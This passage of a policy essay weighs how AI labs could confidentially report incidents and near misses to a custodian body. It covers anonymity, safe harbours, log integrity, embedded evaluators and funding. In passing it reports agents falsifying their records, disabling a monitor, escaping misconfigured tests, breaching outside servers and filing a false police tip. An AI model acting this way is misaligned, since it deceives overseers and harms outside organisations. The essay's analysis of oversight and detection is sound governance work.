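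| Invented: agent disables its own monitor during an internal test | Perhaps, as a near miss | Yes |
| Invented: hacker's hidden instructions make an agent steal files | Yes | No |

The federal definition is better suited to a developer's own failures. A victim may not know whether anybody instructed the agent, so SAFE's definition suits victims better. The TechRadar article similarly objects that the federal practices are written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, although most of the organisations that agents have attacked were doing neither.

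The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. Developers should then file any legally required reports. After that, the agencies ask them to voluntarily share information on control incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA, focusing on what the agents did without permission and why. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should give the public details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

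Several of the practices are about detecting incidents, which caused more of the delay in 2026 than filing did. They include monitoring each layer of the system, testing whether the monitors work, and planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't be. Another is keeping logs that agents cannot alter, a sensible precaution given that some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records. A developer that followed this advice would detect more incidents but might not report them.

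When a developer detects an incident late, other organisations may also have deleted their evidence of it. According to a TechRadar article, organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false police tip, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. By then, the companies might no longer have had records to check against Google's account.

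The same author counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and estimates that the true number of incidents is over 80. His company sells security services, and he does not explain his tally in detail. Dividing the first figure by the second would not give a reporting rate, because one account may describe several incidents.

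The practices do not address legal privilege, according to a National Law Review article, which advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate. A firm that follows this advice may send the government a less detailed account and keep the candid one for its lawyers. The article also predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If courts adopt that benchmark, hiding an incident could become more expensive even though reporting is voluntary.

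According to MeriTalk, NIST has a road map for further guidance, under which it would update its main guide to incident response and study what developers need to report and share. The road map sets no deadlines.

### The White House's demand for disclosure

On 9 October, a week before the agencies called reporting voluntary, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, as Curi, Caputo and Fried reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). Anthropic had just told the government about the visa applications. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the task force considers disclosure a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but that it gave no means of checking compliance and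 no sanctions.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's leaders as warning that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system for labs to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It did not discuss new laws or rules. Its 120 days run until mid-February 2027.

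Two days later Clayton said that Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force was considering whether to make reporting mandatory. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, had already said in an interview that the government wanted ways to verify companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Unlike a demand for disclosure alone, verification would raise the chance of discovery, q.

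In November, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. They thought the agencies' policies on when to act against companies might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

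This would be the closest thing to a federal safe harbour that AI developers have had, but the agencies' restraint would not stop a state attorney general or an injured company from suing. Developers also can't be sure what will happen after the 12 months, since an investigation can easily take longer than that. The agencies could withdraw their leniency early, much as the aviation regulator narrowed its waiver.

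On 3 December the task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed to. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House announced no date for the incident reporting system.

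### Whether NIST could be a neutral recipient

NIST looks like a natural counterpart to NASA because it does research, writes standards and can't fine AI developers. But pilots trusted NASA partly because it kept their names from the regulator. The October practices include no comparable barrier between NIST and the rest of the government, and they call for developers to send the same information to the NSA.

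Some of the people who would receive or use the reports are also among those who threaten developers. Clayton leads both the task force and the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Andrew Ferguson, another leader of the task force, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which Shorouk News says has been preparing for legal action against AI companies over product safety. There is no evidence that anyone has passed a voluntary report to the commission's lawyers, but a lab has to decide whether to report before it can know if that will happen. In 1975, pilots sent the aviation regulator almost no reports despite its promise not to punish them.

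NIST's independence is also in doubt. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) would take the reports. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two former officials who said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI has no permanent leader, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

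Some critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Labs might instead fear that officials will use a candid report against a company they dislike. Either suspicion would make the centre less useful as an intermediary. Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it would need to analyse more than a few reports.

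CAISSI has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. If it treated incident reports the same way, developers would get little in return for reporting and other firms would learn nothing. NIST could fill NASA's role more credibly if it alone received the reports and a firm rule barred it from sharing developers' names with other agencies. The White House is instead having a Pentagon official build a separate system.

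### Singapore's proposed pilot

Foreign governments have even less access to American developers' records. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He was speaking at an online meeting that Finland and Norway hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that countries would first agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange that information securely, and test this before considering a wider framework.

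Wong pointed out that governments get their information about the safety of frontier models from the developers. Governments and businesses also use the models, and they see serious failures and near misses themselves. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he wanted to use the pilot to learn from such cases even when no existing rule requires anyone to report them.

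Reports from users could supply part of the second list that AI incident reporting lacks, against which officials could check developers' reports. If a ministry in Singapore and a bank in Norway both reported that the same model had ignored its instructions, officials could check whether the developer had reported it too. Users would not see a failure in a lab's own tests unless it reached their systems, as OpenAI's agents reached the Medicare portal.

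Agreeing on categories could take longer than Wong's modest first step suggests, because SAFE, the US agencies and the EU already define incidents differently, and standard forms did not suit every American hospital. Neither The Straits Times nor AsiaOne named a country that had agreed to take part, an organisation that would hold the reports, or a starting date.

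## Designing an intermediary for a small number of AI labs

None of the older intermediaries served a few companies that compete as directly as the leading AI labs do, so a designer would have to combine features of several of them.

| Case | Reporter | Custodian | Protection | Independent detection | Sanction for silence | Funding | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (ASRS) | Individuals | NASA | Names removed; many penalties waived | Controllers and computers | Usually none for a harmless near miss | Regulator | Reports rose after the move to NASA, but other things changed too |
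| Railways (C3RS) | Workers at railways that join | NASA | Names removed; no discipline | Managers, for some events | None specific to C3RS | Government | Fewer derailments at three of four volunteer sites, one fall not significant |
| Hospitals (PSOs) | Hospitals | Private bodies | Legal privilege | Medical records | None from the PSO | No federal money | No clear rise in reporting |
| Nuclear (INPO) | Utilities | Association | Confidentiality | Inspections | Pressure on boards; dearer insurance | Members | Mostly testimony |
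| Chemicals (Responsible Care) | Firms | Association | None | Public emissions data; certifiers later | Expulsion, never used in the 1990s | Members | Pollution fell more slowly; probably fewer accidents |
| Gujarat audits | Assigned auditors | State regulator | None | Repeat measurements | Closure, mostly for extreme pollution | Common fund | False readings fell about 80%; filing barely changed |
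| EPA Audit Policy | Firms | Regulator | Lower penalties | Inspections | Full penalty | Government | Mostly minor violations disclosed |
| US cyber exchange | Firms and agencies | CISA | Shield from lawsuits and antitrust claims | Little | None | Government | Participation fell by about two-thirds |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | Association | Limits on how members use reports | None known | None known | Members | No published figures |

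A new body that offered AI labs only confidentiality would have no way to detect silence or punish it.

### Who should receive the reports

Two memos propose a federal hub for the reports. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a voluntary hub, probably at NIST, that would accept reports from companies, researchers and the public. The form would require very little information, and reporters could reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress guarantee confidentiality by law and protect employees who report.

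The hub would give contributors earlier or fuller access to its data. A firm could keep its report out of this exchange but would then lose the extra access. This reward is sensible because labs want to know about one another's failures. But Croxton and colleagues also suggest that staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to minimise retribution. A lab's lawyers would probably advise against filing on those terms. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year, at least as much as the entire budget of NIST's existing AI centre.

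Avin and colleagues proposed a trusted third party that would accept anonymous disclosures through a secure portal, with transparent procedures for collecting and anonymising reports. If the recipient never learns which lab filed a report, no court or agency can force it to identify the lab. But it also can't phone the lab with questions, check its account of the incident or give it a receipt to show a regulator.

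In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel write that outside researchers who find a flaw often tell nobody, or tell only one of the developers it affects. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to every affected developer, host and agency, and to the public after a delay. A standard form would describe the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. This would work well for a fault that several models share, but less well for an escape that happened once inside a lab. Their proposed safe harbour protects researchers from developers, but doesn't cover a developer that reports itself.

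*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report directly to government. Only government would see details of a model's architecture and training. Reports of incidents and near misses would also go to independent experts, and to other developers that contribute reports themselves. This condition gives labs a reason to join, but a lab could meet it by sending only harmless material.

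Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, goes further and would require developers to report incidents within 24 hours to an agency that can investigate and order changes. Before releasing a model, the developer would write down its argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. This definition can cover near misses without a long list of harms, though a developer could write vague claims that almost nothing would weaken. The proposal covers only models already released to the public, but many of the incidents of 2026 began in training or internal tests.

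These channels can coexist. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* argues for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. The most promising custodian for labs' reports of their own near misses is probably a public body with its own statute and no power to issue fines. An association of five or six rivals would find it hard to discipline a member, and labs would tell a regulator less.

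### Hiding one lab among five

Suppose five labs take part, and one sends the custodian this account. In October, an agent in a training run with live internet access found a working password for an outside company's server and tried to log in, but the server was offline. The custodian removes the lab's name and publishes the rest.

Before reading the account, an outsider would give each lab a one-in-five chance of being the source. But only labs A and B train agents with live internet access, so the chance for each rises to one in two. Lab A publicly paused such training in September, so the source must be B.

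Lab A could identify B without the date, as soon as it read about the internet access, because it knows the account does not describe its own training run. If k labs fit a description equally well, an outsider has a 1/k chance of guessing the source, but a rival that also fits has a 1/(k − 1) chance. To keep that rival's chance at one in three or lower, the description has to fit at least four of the five labs. In aviation, by comparison, a report of straying from an assigned altitude could fit thousands of pilots.

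Kolt and colleagues recognise that readers could infer a developer's identity from the evaluations it ran. They propose removing names from the version shared with other developers and outside experts, and giving trusted government bodies the full version.

Delaying publication helps hide the source from outsiders. If the custodian waited a year and gave only the year of the event, the report would again fit both A and B, though A would still know the source was B. But the delay also holds up the warning. Anthropic's models were getting out of misconfigured tests from April 2026, and a warning filed that month but held for six months would have arrived in October, long after Anthropic had found the problem itself.

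Pooling several events hides more. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate their reports. The custodian might report that labs recorded seven attempts to log in to outside servers last quarter. A lab that had two of them would know that the other four labs had five, but not which labs. But nobody would learn why the attempts happened. Coarse categories have the same drawback. "An agent exceeded its permissions" could describe an incident at any of the five labs, but an engineer couldn't work out from it what to check.

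A better compromise is for the custodian to tell all five labs immediately to check a particular setting, without saying whether anything had gone wrong, and to publish a pooled account later. It could also require every lab to reply. The lab that reported the fault would then be one of five answering the same question, and the custodian would learn how common the fault was. This works only when the fault is specific enough to check. If a model deceives its developer in a new way, there may be no particular setting to check.

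The custodian would become a target, because it would hold detailed accounts of how the most capable models get past their controls. Experts consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* warned of data leaks and attacks on the reporting infrastructure. NASA limits this danger by destroying its original reports, but a custodian that wants to check reports later can't destroy everything. It could leave the full logs with the lab and keep only the account and the lab's identity, under separate security.

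### Protection and negligent firms

GovAI makes seven recommendations for incident reporting laws, and six of them add duties or scrutiny. Developers would have to report near misses and incidents inside the lab, preserve specified data, and make agents easier to trace. They would also have to plan repairs, which someone would check, and the rest of the industry would learn from what happened. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The remaining recommendation is to pilot safe harbours that encourage candid, early reports.

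A pilot would let legislators abandon the idea if reporting did not improve. But a lab deciding whether to file near the end of the pilot will worry about losing protection afterwards, so any report filed during the pilot should stay protected permanently.

The main objection to immunity is that it shields negligent firms. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, distinguishes ordinary liability, which compensates victims and deters harm, from immunity that firms earn through measures such as audits and disclosure. If immunity extends to victims' lawsuits, victims lose compensation in exchange for the firm's candour. Waiving a regulator's fine takes nothing from victims, but it can still encourage carelessness.

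Suppose a lab can save 5 by testing agents in a badly built environment, but doing so creates a 20% chance of an incident. The penalty for an incident is 40, and outsiders discover three out of four incidents that a lab hides. Hiding an incident therefore costs 30 on average, so using the bad environment has an expected cost of 6. This is more than the 5 saved, so the lab builds a better one. If reporting brought full immunity, the expected cost would fall to zero and the lab would use the bad environment.

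A reduced penalty of 27 avoids this. The lab would rather report an incident than hide it, because hiding it carries an expected penalty of 30. Carelessness still carries an expected penalty of 5.4, which is more than it saves. But if outsiders discovered only half of hidden incidents, the expected penalty would be 20 for hiding one and 4 for carelessness, so the lab would be careless even without leniency. Better detection would then matter more than the exact size of the discount.

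A full waiver is easier to defend for near misses, since nobody has suffered a loss. It would need at least these exclusions:

- **Harm.** If an agent injures someone, or damages or copies an outsider's data, the lab faces the ordinary penalty and the victim can sue. The lab's account to the custodian can still stay confidential.
- **Concealment.** A lab loses all protection if it deletes logs, gives the custodian a false answer or punishes an employee for reporting. Records that an agent falsified without the lab's knowledge should not count against the lab.
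- **Late reports.** The clock starts when any employee first sees evidence of the event. The lab gets the full waiver for ten days and half of it until day 30, but nothing once a victim, a regulator or a journalist has asked it about the event. A question that the custodian sends to every lab does not end the protection.

The sliding scale for late reports matters because a lab that missed a strict ten-day limit would have no reason to report on day 11. Starting the clock when the first employee sees signs of an incident is harsh on a large company, where one person may see a strange log entry and not understand it, but a later start would reward companies that escalate problems poorly.

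Labs will also want legal privilege for what they send. A narrow version would keep the lab's account of the incident out of court but leave the logs and other original records available to victims. The law should provide that a single report to the custodian satisfies the duty to report and remains privileged, because American hospitals risk losing privilege for a report when they write it partly for the state. It should also let the custodian publish how many reports it receives each quarter, since the hospitals' privilege has kept even that number secret.

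### Checking what labs leave out

A custodian can't check a report against records that no longer exist. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the EU AI Act's logging rules require companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but do not specify fields for an agent's use of tools, its changes to stored memory or the tasks it delegates to other agents. Six months may also be too short, since OpenAI's disclosures in September 2026 included an incident from October 2025.

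Longer retention costs money and can conflict with privacy law. Labs could instead keep the logs themselves and send the custodian a cryptographic hash of each day's files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. The custodian could then detect later tampering without reading the lab's secrets, though it could not detect an event that the lab never logged.

GovAI's recommendation on attribution addresses a problem that victims had in 2026, when Hugging Face suspected a frontier lab but could not tell which one. Agents could carry an identifier that their developer recognises, though an escaped agent might drop it and a hacker could copy it to blame somebody else. The custodian could also take the victim's records and ask every lab whether its systems had contacted the server at the time they show. A signed denial that later proved false would count as concealment.

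Victims and users will sometimes know about incidents that the developer does not. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that developers have trouble observing what happens with open-weight models, which other people can download and run. They recommend collecting reports from everyone involved in deploying a model.

Employees are the other source, but talking to outsiders can put their jobs at risk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right, employees who see such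 a dispute will want to know exactly what they may tell an outsider. The law would have to name the custodian as a lawful recipient and override any confidentiality agreement that forbids disclosure to it.

More reporting duties could also lead labs to look less hard for safety problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. A reporting law for AI therefore also needs to require some monitoring.

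### Embedded evaluators and statutory auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This could raise q, the chance that someone discovers an unreported incident, more than any other measure the labs have promised, but the size of the increase depends on the contracts.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, and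 METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Only METR has these terms so far, and evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier need the company's approval before they publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi argues that the evaluators get much less access than employees, because the projects are short, evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages and OpenAI limits whom they can interview. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents but got the narrower task of looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

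Even that assignment could help measure reporting. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, so it could produce something close to an independent count for one training run. If it found 50 serious failures and the monitors had flagged 30 of them, that would suggest the monitors catch about 60% of serious failures of the kind METR can find.

Another evaluator, Apollo Research, can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule reduces the risk of publishing gossip, but conversations may be the only evidence of who knew about an incident and why they didn't pass it on.

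Evaluators may also hold back when no contract requires it. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It let participants leave the exercise silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims.

Labs also worry about leaks to rivals. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but with so few qualified evaluators it would also make labs harder to compare. A milder rule could apply only to individuals, so their organisation could still work at several labs.

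An auditor with a statutory role would not need a lab's invitation. Matias and Zhang list regular audits among the requirements of New York's RAISE Act. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would combine independent audits with incident reporting and override state law on three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*. An audit won't reveal hidden incidents if the auditor only confirms that the lab has a reporting procedure. The law would have to give auditors the right to choose samples of logs and compare them with the reports the lab filed.

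### Who pays and who governs

Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consultancy it chose as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Many independent assessors are small, so they can easily become dependent on a lab's money, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*.

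Pooled funding would weaken that dependence. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework supports pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. A September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund them and neutrally assign them to audits.

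A levy on five labs could also pay for the custodian. If it cost $25 million a year, the top of the estimate for the federal hub, each lab would owe $5 million. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, so its share would be about 2.5% of its average annual investment. But if the levy were voluntary, any lab could cut the budget by a fifth by leaving. Taxpayers could fund the custodian instead, though Congress could then cut its budget for reasons unrelated to its work.

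Kolt and colleagues suggest something like a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually if they took part in good faith. This would give a voluntary scheme a penalty milder than expulsion. Someone would still have to decide whether a silent lab had acted in bad faith or had nothing to report, and that requires evidence from outside the lab.

Labs should probably have some seats on the governing board, because they understand the technology and will report more to a body they can observe. They should not have a majority, since most of them would benefit from a narrow definition of a near miss. Employees, independent researchers and organisations that AI agents have attacked could hold the other seats. No board member from a lab should see individual reports.

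Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient to have strong security, technical skill, independence, and the resources and legal authority to act. That legal authority conflicts with the case for a custodian that can't punish. A regulator could hold the authority instead, and receive named reports only in defined circumstances.

### When the custodian must pass a report on

A short list in the statute of when the custodian must disclose information is safer than leaving it to the custodian's discretion, because a lab can check the list before it files a report. The custodian should give the lab's name to the regulator if an agent caused harm above a stated threshold, if there is evidence of a serious crime, or if the lab concealed something. It should also make sure that anyone in immediate danger gets a warning with the detail they need to protect themselves.

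Arnold and Llerena argue that important information should reach legislators, federal agencies and close allies, because reports achieve little if they stay in a state agency with limited authority. They note that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' internal assessments, and that the EU can make confidentiality agreements with other countries that would let European officials share what they receive.

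Sharing reports with other agencies would make better use of each report, but it might reduce the number of reports, because a lab that trusts the custodian may not trust all of those agencies. The custodian could share the technical content widely and withhold the lab's name unless one of the listed conditions applied. With five labs, the name will often be easy to guess, so the law should also bar enforcement agencies from using the shared content against the lab that supplied it.

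### One near miss, day by day

Under this hypothetical design, labs have ten days to send the custodian an account of any near miss involving a real outside system, such as when the agent found a password and tried to log in to an offline server. Attempts that stay within a test environment go into a monthly summary, because the large labs have tens of thousands of incidents to review. If an agent gets into an outside system, the lab must also tell the victim and the regulator within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened.

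| Day | Confidential channel | Mandatory notice to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent tries to log in. Lab B's monitor records this but alerts nobody. | None due |
| 3 | An engineer notices and tells her manager, who thinks it trivial. The ten days begin. | None due |
| 5 | The engineer reports it to the custodian, which keeps her name secret. | None due |
| 6 | The custodian asks all five labs to search for similar attempts and reply within five days. | None due |
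| 8 | B finds the attempt, warns the outside company about the password and files a report. The custodian issues a receipt. | None due if the agent never got in |
| 9 | The custodian phones B and learns that a shared testing tool had left an internet connection open. It tells all five labs to check the tool. | If the company finds that the password worked on another server, B has until day 12 |
| 11 | The labs' replies are due. One other lab has found the same open connection. | None due for the original near miss |
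| 30 | B sends a plan for preventing a repeat. | None due |
| 90 | An outside evaluator checks the repair and samples B's logs. | The regulator gets a quarterly count without names |

B files five days after the engineer first saw the attempt, so it qualifies for the full waiver. If the company discovers a successful log-in, the near miss becomes an incident, and B has to identify itself to the regulator. It keeps the waiver only if the agent caused no harm.

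Under California's law alone, B would probably not have had to report the event, because nobody was harmed and the agent did not try to deceive its developer. Under a confidential channel open only to companies, the manager's judgement on day 3 might have ended the matter. In this example, the engineer's report and the custodian's power to demand answers reveal the event. If she had not looked at the log, the first chance to find it might have been the evaluator's sample on day 90.

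The weak point is that the engineer's manager could easily guess she had made the report, because she raised the matter with him two days before she reported it and three days before the custodian's question arrived. The custodian could make guessing harder by sending similar questions at random times throughout the year, including when nobody has reported anything. The labs would have to do more searches, but a question from the custodian would no longer show that an employee had spoken to it.
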